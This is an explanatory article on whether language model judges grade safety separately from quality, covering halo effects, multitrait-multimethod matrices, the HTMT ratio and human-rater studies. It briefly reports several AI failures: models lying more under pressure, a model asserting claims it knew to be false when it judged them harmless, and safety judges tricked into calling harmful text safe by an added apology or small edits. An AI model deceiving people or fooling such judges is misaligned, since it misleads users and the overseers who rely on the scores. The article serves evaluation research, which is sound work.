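# Do language model judges score safety separately from quality?

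## What would it mean for a judge to tell safety apart from quality?

A language model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies answers written by other language models or by people. Researchers started using these judges because chatbots write open-ended text that no answer key covers, and because human raters are slower and usually cost more. Many judges now grade several properties of an answer at once, such as its safety, its honesty and how well it does the task. Separate grades are useful only if they carry separate information, which they don't if the judge gives every property the same grade based on one overall impression of the answer.

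### What a judge reads and returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in describing the judge as a function. The inputs are the item to grade, the criteria, the type of comparison and sometimes a reference answer. The output is a score, a ranking or a label, and it can include an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The judge can be one model, several models voting as a "jury", or a model working with a human.

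In the simplest format, the judge gives a response a single score. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Nobody can tell from the score which of the three properties raised or lowered it. Pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers to one question and picks the better one, has the same drawback.

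A criterion is a line in a scoring guide that asks a rater to assess one property. In the multi-criterion format, the judge gives a score for each criterion. The prompt in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists the criteria with short descriptions and asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 for each, with no explanation. Other researchers send the judge each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs because criteria graded together may influence one another's scores.

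Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by judges' verdicts. Judges' verdicts also appear in safety reports. In the main alignment test that the AI company Anthropic runs on its models, one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a separate judge scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, according to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. In training, a judge's score becomes the reward that shapes the next model. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which OpenAI used for GPT-5, penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so it needs a way to tell safety apart from helpfulness.

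### Three traits and how they come apart

A trait is a property of an answer that a score is supposed to measure. Harmlessness is how well an answer avoids causing or enabling harm, and many studies call it "safety". Capability, often called "quality" or "helpfulness", is how well an answer does the task, including its correctness, completeness and usefulness. Honesty is the degree to which an answer states what the answering model holds true, with appropriate confidence.

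A response can be capable but harmful, like expert instructions for a crime, or harmless but useless, like a refusal to answer an innocent question. Models can differ in this way too. Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly less harmless than the earlier Claude Opus 5 but slightly more willing to help. In its 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model avoided assisting with 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for Opus 5. On innocent requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. Some of the failures on harmful requests were close calls. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. A person who wanted practical help might rate that reply highly, even though it fails a strict harmlessness criterion.

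*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy, which are easily confused. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, and calls the model inaccurate when that belief is false. A model can therefore be wrong without lying, or lie despite knowing the right answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but, if anything, less honest under pressure to lie. The rank correlations with training compute were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

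An honest answer, such as an accurate recipe for a poison, can still be harmful. A dishonest answer may also do little harm. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets they can take in a day. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* sets the limit for 500mg tablets at eight in 24 hours, taken one or two at a time with at least four hours between doses. For 1g tablets the limit is four. People who weigh less than 50kg may need a lower dose, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

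A judge might have to score four replies. The first sets out the NHS guidance clearly. The second apologises, gives no number and suggests asking a pharmacist. The third is fluent, well organised and reassuring, but gives a daily limit that is double the real one. The fourth has the right figures and the warning about the liver, but is badly misspelt.

The table shows invented scores, from 1 to 5, that two judges might give. The first judge scores safety separately from quality, while the second rates overall goodness and gives polished responses higher scores.

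| Answer | Harmlessness | Honesty | Capability | Overall-goodness judge, on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fluent, dangerous dose | 1 | 5 or 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Misspelt but correct | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Some of these cells are debatable. Under a stricter scoring guide, the refusal might lose a point for harmlessness, since a person left without an answer may guess. No judge can settle the dangerous answer's honesty from the reply alone, because the answer is an honest mistake if the model believes its figure but a lie if the model gives the correct limit whenever someone asks neutrally.

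The overall-goodness judge makes its worst error on harmlessness, where it scores the dangerous dose above the correct but misspelt answer. Its scores for harmlessness and capability correlate perfectly. But the discriminating judge's scores for those two traits also correlate, at 0.57, because a wrong dose is both harmful and a failure at the task. Removing the refusal from the set of answers raises the same judge's correlation to 0.97, close to the overall-goodness judge's 1.

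### What the scores could be measuring

Psychologists have terms for this problem, most of them coined for human raters. A method is any way of obtaining a score, such as a particular judge, a human panel, a classifier, or a scoring format. A score has convergent validity when different methods agree on the same trait, as when a judge and a panel of pharmacists give similar harmlessness scores to the same replies. It has discriminant validity when scores for different traits are no more closely related than the traits themselves.

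Some correlation between scores is legitimate. True covariance is correlation between traits that exists in the answers, whoever rates them, like the 0.57 above. Halo is any correlation a rater adds beyond what the answers justify. In the extreme case, most of the variation in a rater's scores comes from a general-impression factor, a single underlying score for how good the answer is. That impression can come from safety as well as polish. A judge whose impression depended on the dose would also mark down the dangerous answer's clear prose, so its clarity scores would be wrong even though its harmlessness scores looked faultless.

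A judge's scores on several criteria have three possible explanations. The judge may be scoring separate traits. It may be spreading one impression over all of them, which is called halo. Or the traits may actually be correlated in the answers, so that even a perfect judge would give similar scores across the criteria. These explanations can combine, so part of a high correlation may be true covariance and the rest halo.

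Safety and quality scores may well correlate because the two really do vary together (true covariance), rather than because a judge's impression of one affects its score for the other (halo). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also more helpful on legitimate ones. The two results come from different kinds of request, so a judge's impression of one answer is unlikely to have affected the score for the other. Safety and helpfulness would therefore correlate across those models even without halo. Similarly, people who organise an essay well often spell well too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes raw correlations between criteria mostly to the writers' real abilities, and so does not treat them as evidence of halo on their own.

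### Why one agreement figure cannot decide

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people. According to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, early studies relied chiefly on correlations between judges' scores and human ratings in existing benchmarks. These correlations test convergent validity. In a follow-up, *LLJ Cards* (2026), Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues point out that a match with one chosen reference captures only one aspect of a measurement's validity.

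The paracetamol replies show that a judge can agree with human raters on most pairs and still fail on safety. Suppose the raters put the clear answer first, then the misspelt one, the refusal and the dangerous dose. The overall-goodness judge agrees with them on four of the six pairs, and both disagreements involve the dangerous answer. On ordinary questions, perhaps one pair in twenty contains a dangerous reply. If the judge errs only on those pairs, it will agree with people at least 95% of the time.

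A judge's harmlessness scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge does not tell safety apart from quality. The correlation could arise because both recognise danger, but it could equally arise because both follow their general impression of an answer, in which case the judge gets credit for copying the human halo effect. Or the judge may be scoring only capability, in a set of answers where the incompetent ones happen to be the harmful ones.

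Agreement can even come from cues unrelated to the trait. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers, and tested them on five public sets of labels that researchers use to test judges. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. Matching two thirds of those votes would therefore not show that a judge understood anything about the answers.

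Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) discusses an earlier mental health study in which judges agreed very little with human raters, and suggests that a 10-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused this. A pooled figure hides differences between criteria, which *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found to be large. A single figure also provides no comparison across traits. Psychology's standard tool for comparing traits is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

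### The case for worrying, and what is at stake

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue that language model judges are being adopted faster than they are being checked. They say judges often conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so a score on one may partly reflect the other. They cite earlier work in which judges used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. On safety, they cite experiments in which adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead a judge to classify it as harmless, and others in which small changes to outputs led judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as safe. They interpret these results to mean that safety judges rely on loose proxies for safety, such as whether the answering model refused.

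This position paper gathers other people's results and does not measure conflation itself. Fluency and relevance are also quite different from harmlessness and capability. The apology result is striking, but it probably isn't a halo effect. An apology makes a text look like a refusal, and refusals usually do the task poorly, so a judge misled by the apology is measuring harmlessness badly rather than mistaking capability for safety. The instructions may also cause some of the confusion. The paper compares three studies that asked judges to rate the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark: one gave its own definition, one gave none, and one used the original wording but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

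If judges do conflate safety with quality, a safety leaderboard would become a second capability leaderboard. That would invite what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, presenting improved capabilities as evidence of safer behaviour. Safety reports would also lose findings like the one about Fable 5.1, whose harmless response rate was 1.67 percentage points lower than Opus 5's while its needless refusals fell to zero. A judge scoring on general impression would blend the two changes, but a company deciding where to deploy the model needs to know about both.

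Training would suffer most directly from a judge that scores only overall goodness. *Open Rubric System* (2026) observes that rubric-based systems often combine the separate criteria into one weighted reward. If the scores are distinct, a developer who finds the model too reckless can put more weight on harmlessness. With an overall-goodness judge, changing the weights has no effect. The fluent, dangerous paracetamol answer scores 4 on every criterion, so any set of weights that adds up to one gives it a reward of 4, and the misspelt, correct answer a reward of 3.

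## How can the separation be measured?

A researcher who has only one judge's scores cannot tell halo from true covariance, and can only judge whether the correlation between its harmlessness and capability grades looks too high. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike judged a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality to be unreasonably high, and attributed it to halo. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a comparison that relies less on common sense. It requires at least two traits, each measured in at least two ways.

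### The matrix and its requirements

Campbell and Fiske treat every score as a combination of a trait and a method. A harmlessness score from judge A depends partly on how harmless the answer is and partly on judge A's scoring tendencies, which also affect its other scores. The multitrait-multimethod matrix has four kinds of cell, because the two scores being correlated can share a trait, a method, both or neither.

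| Kind of cell | Trait | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Same | Same | Judge A's harmlessness scores on two occasions |
| Validity | Same | Different | A's harmlessness scores and B's harmlessness scores |
| Heterotrait-monomethod, here "within-judge" | Different | Same | A's harmlessness scores and A's capability scores |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod, here "cross-judge" | Different | Different | A's harmlessness scores and B's capability scores |

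Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for reading the matrix. The first, which tests convergent validity, is that the validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to make further checks worthwhile. The other three test discriminant validity. Judge A's harmlessness scores should match judge B's harmlessness scores better than they match B's scores for honesty or capability, and also better than they match A's own scores for those traits. Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same within each judge and between the two. For example, if harmlessness and honesty are the closest pair in A's scores, they should also be the closest pair in B's scores and between the two judges.

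Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected from the psychology of their day failed badly. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The honesty ratings correlated at 0.74 with the courtesy ratings but at only 0.12 with the honesty test, a mismatch that the ratings alone could not have revealed.

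### Two invented judges

The matrix below uses invented numbers. Judges A and B have each scored the same answers on harmlessness (H), honesty (T) and capability (C). The validity values are in bold. The example leaves out the reliabilities, which would fill the diagonal.

| | A: H | A: T | A: C | B: H | B: T | B: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: H** | – | | | | | |
| **A: T** | 0.75 | – | | | | |
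| **A: C** | 0.78 | 0.80 | – | | | |
| **B: H** | **0.62** | 0.48 | 0.50 | – | | |
| **B: T** | 0.48 | **0.50** | 0.47 | 0.75 | – | |
| **B: C** | 0.50 | 0.47 | **0.70** | 0.78 | 0.80 | – |

The two judges' scores for the same trait correlate moderately, which shows some convergent validity. Each of these correlations is also higher than the cross-judge correlations between that trait and the others. The margin is large for capability (0.70 against 0.50 and 0.47) but small for honesty (0.50 against 0.48 and 0.47). The two judges' scores therefore share some information specific to each trait.

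However, every validity value is lower than every within-judge value. For example, judge A's harmlessness scores correlate more strongly with A's capability scores (0.78) than with B's harmlessness scores (0.62). This indicates judge-specific halo, in which each judge's overall impression affects all three of its scores and isn't shared by the other judge. The pattern of correlations is also inconsistent, since honesty and capability are the most strongly correlated pair within each judge but the least strongly correlated pair between judges. That inconsistency means little here because the values are so close together.

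Campbell and Fiske estimate how much a method, here the judge, contributes to a correlation by comparing each within-judge correlation with the matching cross-judge one, provided that the scores are about equally reliable. Harmlessness and honesty correlate at 0.75 within a judge and 0.48 between judges, a drop of 0.27. The drops for the other two pairs are 0.28 and 0.33. A study with only one judge would have reported correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 and could not have shown that over a third of each depended on the judge.

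The remaining correlations, from 0.47 to 0.50, are harder to explain. They may be true covariance, or they may come from a halo effect that the judges share. Two judges who both favour polished prose will give polished answers higher scores on everything, so the correlation remains even when the scores come from different judges. The matrix can't separate this shared halo from true covariance because it identifies halo only where the methods differ.

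### One ratio for each pair of traits

Comparing cells one by one becomes tedious in a large matrix, and a few exceptions can leave the verdict unclear. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, condenses the comparison into one number for each pair of traits. It divides the average correlation between measures of two different traits by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each trait. For harmlessness and honesty, using the cross-judge values, this gives:

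HTMT = 0.48 / √(0.62 × 0.50) = 0.86

The same calculation gives 0.76 for harmlessness and capability and 0.79 for honesty and capability. A ratio of 1 would mean the scores do not distinguish the two traits at all. Researchers usually set the limit at 0.85, although some allow 0.90. The invented judges fail to separate harmlessness from honesty under the 0.85 limit but separate all three traits under the 0.90 limit.

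That verdict depends on a difference of 0.01, which is far smaller than the sampling error in most studies. With 100 answers, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.62. Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval is therefore more useful than treating it as a pass mark.

The choice of correlations matters even more. HTMT comes from questionnaire research, where each trait has several questions and the formula averages all the correlations between one trait's questions and another's. Standard software given the six scores above would therefore average the within-judge correlations along with the cross-judge ones. The ratios would rise to 1.10 for harmlessness and honesty, 0.97 for harmlessness and capability, and 1.07 for honesty and capability. The earlier ratios, which use only cross-judge correlations, estimate how closely the traits are related without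 judge-specific halo. These higher ratios include that halo, so a study that reports an HTMT for judges needs to state which correlations it averaged.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, also object to the name HTMT, which they think falsely suggests a link to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. They prove that HTMT is an old statistic, a correlation corrected for measurement error under the strict assumption that all measures of a trait are equally good. They prefer to estimate the corrected correlation with a factor model and to treat discriminant validity as a matter of degree.

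No threshold on the ratio can distinguish a halo effect from true covariance between safety and quality. In the paracetamol example, even a perfect judge would fail the 0.85 test if the refusal were removed from the set of answers.

### Noise and the correction for it

Random error in the scores lowers correlations, and it lowers some more than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If two sets of scores have independent errors, the observed correlation equals the error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that square root recovers the error-free value, a step called correction for attenuation:

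corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Noise can reverse the comparisons in the matrix. Suppose that, without error, two judges' honesty scores would correlate at 0.80, while honesty and capability would correlate at 0.65 within each judge. The judges would pass because the first correlation is higher. But if honesty scores have a reliability of only 0.5, perhaps because the scoring guide is vague, and capability scores have a reliability of 0.9, the honesty correlation between judges falls to 0.40, because both sets of scores are noisy. The correlation between honesty and capability falls only to 0.44. The judges now appear to have more halo than trait, although only the noise in their scores has changed.

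Correcting for unreliability doesn't always strengthen the case for a measure. The reliability was 0.80 for the schoolchildren's honesty ratings and 0.38 for the word-association test. Correcting for both raises their correlation from 0.12 to 0.22. The same correction raises the correlation between rated honesty and rated courtesy from 0.74 to 0.91, so these two ratings look even less distinct.

The correction for unreliability depends on what counts as error. A researcher can measure a judge's reliability by asking for the same score twice, rewording the prompt or comparing several judges, and each method captures a different source of error. A judge that repeats its scores exactly is perfectly reliable by the first method, even if a small change to the prompt's wording would alter every score. HTMT already corrects for unreliability, using agreement between judges as the measure of reliability,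 so a further correction would adjust for the same noise twice.

Errors may also be correlated. If a judge misreads an answer and then scores three criteria in one response, the misreading affects all three scores. Campbell and Fiske warn that such shared errors raise correlations within a method, while errors in separate methods lower correlations between methods. Dividing an inflated correlation by a reliability below 1 inflates it further, and Rönkkö and Cho note that corrected correlations can exceed 1.

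The choice of answers also affects the result. If almost every answer in a set is harmless, harmlessness scores hardly vary, and their correlations with everything else shrink. Campbell and Fiske considered it especially hazardous for some traits to vary less than others. This is normal in chatbot traffic, where harmful answers are much rarer than poor ones.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the answers alone can affect a reliability figure. Classical test theory is the body of statistics behind the correction above. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist and known correct verdicts, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. On the 180 answers with usable output, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain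 no errors. The judge's 0.52 therefore reflects the answers and does not measure its reliability.

In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, even though the judge's error rate stayed at the measured 4.72%. Independent errors at the judge's actual rates would have produced a coefficient of about 0.47 on average, but the judge tended to repeat its errors within an answer or a question, and this clustering raised the coefficient again. Zhu recommends publishing each coefficient alongside its value for the correct verdicts and the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. In this test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, and these rates are much more informative than the coefficient of 0.52.

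### Splitting a score into its sources

Factor models estimate all these influences at once. A factor is an unobserved variable that accounts for correlations among observed scores. In a trait-method model, a harmlessness score from judge A depends on a harmlessness factor, a factor for judge A, and noise. The trait factors may correlate, as harmlessness and capability do in real answers.

If the two judges behave alike and their personal impressions are unrelated, the invented matrix can be solved by hand. A trait's share of the variation in its scores is then the correlation between the judges on that trait, which is 0.62 for harmlessness. The judge's impression must account for the drops of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.33 from within-judge to cross-judge correlations. Its share of the variation in harmlessness scores is 0.27 × 0.28 / 0.33, or 0.23, and noise makes up the remaining 0.15.

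A bifactor model replaces the correlated traits with one general factor that affects every score and a narrower, unrelated factor for each trait. The general factor's share in harmlessness, calculated from the cross-judge correlations, is 0.48 × 0.50 / 0.47, or 0.51. That leaves 0.11 of the trait's 0.62 for harmlessness alone. The table combines this split with the judge factors.

| Score | General factor | This trait only | Judge's own impression | Noise |
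|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Honesty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Capability | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

Only 5% of the variation in honesty scores is specific to honesty. The last figure in the table is impossible because noise cannot contribute a negative amount of variance. Real data can have these correlations, but this model can produce them only with a negative variance.

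Negative variances are a familiar problem with trait-method models. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, with correlated traits and correlated methods, often produces negative variances or fails to reach a solution, even with data simulated from the model itself. Other versions set the correlations between methods to zero, drop one method factor or represent methods only as correlated errors. These are easier to estimate, but each restricts how a method can affect the scores, and experts disagree about which is best.

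Marsh and colleagues suggest a compromise. A researcher measures each combination of trait and method with several questions, uses a factor model only to remove noise, and then applies Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the resulting correlations, testing each for significance. For judges, this would mean using several differently worded harmlessness criteria instead of one.

A deeper difficulty is that a good fit does not show what the general factor is. With three traits, the bifactor version and the version with correlated traits predict the same correlations, so fit statistics cannot distinguish them. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge in which one analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor, 21.5% to the format of the questions and 11.5% to the subject. The general factor might have been practical competence or familiarity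 with multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it "remains uninterpretable" without more distinct methods and more independent traits.

The problem is worse with a single judge. A one-factor model fits Judge A's three correlations perfectly, and the factor accounts for 73% of the variation in harmlessness scores, 77% in honesty and 83% in capability. But the perfect fit is little evidence for a single factor, since three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The factor also combines the judge's own impression with whatever both judges detect. These limits matter when interpreting studies that report one dominant factor in a judge's scores, which a later section covers.

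### What counts as a second method

Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Asking one judge twice measures its reliability, and asking two judges built on the same base model is closer to repetition than to using a new method. Even judges from rival companies may share errors, because they were trained on much of the same public text. In one of Campbell and Fiske's datasets, staff who assessed trainee psychologists had seen the ratings by the trainees' teammates, and those two sets of ratings agreed better than any others.

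The effect of shared training depends on what the judges share. A shared general impression raises all the cross-judge correlations, both within and between traits. If 0.20 of every cross-judge correlation in the invented matrix came from such an impression, removing it would lower the HTMT for harmlessness and honesty from 0.86 to 0.79. The judges would agree less than they seemed to, but the traits would be more distinct. Campbell and Fiske accept that researchers can often establish only this relative kind of validity, which is agreement on a trait beyond what the methods share.

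A mistake that both judges make about one trait has the opposite effect and lowers the HTMT. Suppose both judges treat any apology as proof of harmlessness. Their harmlessness scores will correlate more strongly, say at 0.80 instead of 0.62, while the other correlations stay the same. The HTMT for harmlessness and honesty then falls to 0.76, well within the limit, because both judges have become worse in the same way. Comparing the two judges with each other cannot reveal this error.

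Adding a human panel to the matrix as a third method can show whether judges' harmlessness scores follow the panel's harmlessness scores more closely than its capability scores. People are prone to the halo effect too, though, and the comparison is less reliable if the same fluent prose impresses them.

Objective checks don't rely on raters' impressions. A table of permitted doses can settle whether a paracetamol answer is dangerous, and comparing a model's statement with its answers to neutral questions gives some evidence of honesty. Campbell and Fiske describe a study by Mayo of 166 people whose peers rated their intelligence and effort. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the same traits correlated at 0.10. From the ratings alone, a researcher could easily have believed that intelligent people work harder. Rated intelligence also correlated at 0.46 with both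 measured intelligence and measured effort.

When a judge poorly matches an objective check, the judge may be wrong, the check may be wrong, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last possibility is serious for honesty, because a criterion about expressed confidence and a test for deliberate lies may capture different behaviour. Judges can also differ without either being wrong. Marsh and colleagues stress that what one study treats as a method, another can treat as a trait. Two judges whose makers set different limits on medical advice may disagree about harmlessness for reasons worth studying.

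Discriminant validity also cannot be conclusively proved, because a matrix can show only that harmlessness scores differ from the other scores in it. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise including traits that should be unrelated. To test a judge, a researcher could include a randomly assigned property, for example whether an answer uses British or American spelling. Any correlation between the judge's scores for spelling convention and for harmlessness would then come from the judge.

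### Two matrices from real judges

*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the matrix to judges of text summaries. It used an existing set of 1,700 summaries by 17 systems, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The experts mostly distinguished the four qualities, and a four-factor model fitted their ratings well. But coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86 in that model, and the researchers suspected that the experts were rating one underlying quality under two names.

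The language model judges were two versions of G-Eval, a prompting method for grading text, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. The published correlations, averaged by kind of cell, are as follows.

| Comparison | Same quality | Different qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Within the experts' combined ratings | – | 0.52 |
| Within G-Eval on GPT-3.5 | – | 0.73 |
| Within G-Eval on GPT-4 | – | 0.71 |
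| Experts and G-Eval on GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| The two versions of G-Eval | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The two judges' scores for different qualities agreed almost as well as their scores for the same quality, and each judge's own scores for different qualities agreed even more closely. A judge's scores for a quality should at least match the experts' scores for that quality better than their scores for any other. The GPT-4 judge failed this test for coherence and fluency. Its coherence scores, for example, correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence scores, but at 0.75 with their scores for fluency and for relevance. All of these correlations would have looked respectable by the usual standard of agreement with humans.

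These correlations are model-level, meaning they compare the 17 systems' average scores rather than scores for single summaries (answer-level). With 17 systems, a gap of 0.03 or 0.05 could be due to chance. Systems that are better on one quality also tend to be better on the others, so average scores give a judge less opportunity to tell the qualities apart. The study doesn't cover harmlessness or honesty, and its judges are several generations old.

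*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable matrix. Its judges read transcripts of conversations about depression and decided whether the text contained enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms, such as poor sleep or fatigue. The matrix covered 560 participants, with the symptoms as traits and five language model protocols as methods. Different protocols agreed on the same symptom at an average of 0.738, while different symptoms within one protocol correlated at only 0.309. The judges therefore met the requirement that the invented pair and G-Eval failed. One likely reason is that the question was narrow, since a general impression has less influence on deciding whether a conversation mentions sleep than on deciding whether an answer is good.

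A later test with a newer panel showed that high agreement did not make the judges right. Xu and colleagues altered transcripts in known ways, for instance by having the patient withdraw a statement, and checked whether people and language model judges recognised the new state of the evidence. People did so in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of change, while individual language model judges did so in 4% to 28%.

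The researchers also tried to remove whatever all of a participant's scores had in common by subtracting each participant's mean from the earlier panel's scores, a step called centring. When they recalculated the correlations, the average for different symptoms fell from 0.309 to −0.069, while the average for the same symptom across protocols fell only from 0.738 to 0.620. The newer panel, of three judges, showed a similar pattern, with centred averages of −0.025 for different symptoms and 0.360 for the same one. The protocols' scores evidently shared information about particular symptoms, as well as about how much evidence each transcript held overall.

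Centring removes halo that raises or lowers all of a participant's scores, but it also removes true covariance between them. A long clinical interview contains more evidence about most symptoms than a short chat does. The typical Chinese hospital interview in the collection had 276 recorded turns, compared with 60 in the main English source. Before centring, different symptoms correlated at 0.512 in the Chinese material and 0.054 in the English. Part of what centring removed may therefore have been a real difference between conversations.

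Centring also pushes correlations below zero. Subtracting the mean of a judge's scores for an answer makes those scores add up to zero, so if one is above the mean, others must be below it. If scores on *k* traits are equally variable, the average correlation between different traits must then be −1/(*k* − 1), regardless of how the judge scores the answers. That is −0.125 for nine traits and −0.5 for three. Xu and colleagues caution that their negative value reflects the effect of centring on the correlations.

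After each invented judge's scores are centred in this way, the correlations between different traits range from −0.59 to −0.42 and average −0.5, as the formula requires. The same-trait correlations between judges are more informative, at 0.47 for harmlessness, 0.38 for honesty and 0.85 for capability. Even these don't measure overall level, because centring turns both a clear, correct paracetamol answer that scores 5 on all three traits and a dangerous lie that scores 1 on all three into a row of zeros.

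## How well do human raters keep traits apart?

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard for a language model judge, but people also show halo effects. Psychologists have studied these effects for over a century and still disagree about how much of the correlation between traits in ordinary ratings is error. The same uncertainty applies to the scores people give chatbot answers.

### From army ratings to a staged interview

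Thorndike's 1920 paper covered army ratings as well as ratings of teachers. One rater scored 137 aviation cadets. According to the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, this rater's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with the scores for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character.

Thorndike considered correlations like these too high and too similar to one another. Intelligence might well help a cadet to lead, but there is no obvious reason for it to correlate almost as strongly with a good physique. The encyclopedia article *Halo effect* quotes Thorndike's averages for three more raters, whose correlations were weaker. Their scores for physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. With 137 cadets, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.62, so chance probably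 doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.51 and 0.31. If all the raters saw similar cadets, differences between the raters probably explain some of it.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argue that correlations between trait ratings cannot by themselves show that halo exists. Pleasant people may really be better looking on average, and raters may hold different standards. They imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama student who likes wit and admires a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters' scores for likability and looks will correlate, although neither rater has let one judgment affect the other.

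In one experiment, 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a filmed interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, flexible and respectful of students. The other half saw a version in which he was cold and distrustful, and explained that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

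Students who saw the warm version rated their liking for the instructor at 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold version. They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent higher. Most of them found his appearance appealing, while most students who saw the cold version found the same appearance irritating. If the two groups were of equal size, the published test statistics imply a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations in liking, 0.87 in the rating of appearance, 0.75 in mannerisms and 0.70 in accent, which makes the effect on each attribute roughly half the effect on liking.

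The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, which would have made him look more appealing. Nisbett and Wilson therefore showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. With so few students, this check could have missed a modest difference, and a silent film can't show whether his accent changed. Even so, the difference in appearance ratings was 0.87 standard deviations with sound and nearly vanished without it, which is strong evidence of a halo effect.

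When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings of his attributes, most said it had made no difference. They asked another 56 whether his attributes had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold instructor said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact liking him less had lowered their ratings of those attributes. A rater's own account of how they reached a score is therefore poor evidence that the score is free of halo.

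Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, a rater who lacks information about an attribute guesses from the overall impression, as when people judge a stranger's personality from a photograph. In the strong form, the impression changes the rating of something the rater can plainly see. The experiment supports the strong form, because raters could see the instructor's face. The weak form is a particular danger when rating honesty, because a rater who reads a single chatbot reply usually cannot tell what the model believes and has to guess.

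### Three causes and how to tell them apart

*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three processes that can produce halo, following an earlier scheme by Fisicaro and Lance. The table lists each process with a prediction that follows from its definition.

| Cause | What the rater does | What happens when one trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | Forms an overall view, which affects the score on every criterion | Every score moves, provided that the change affects the overall view |
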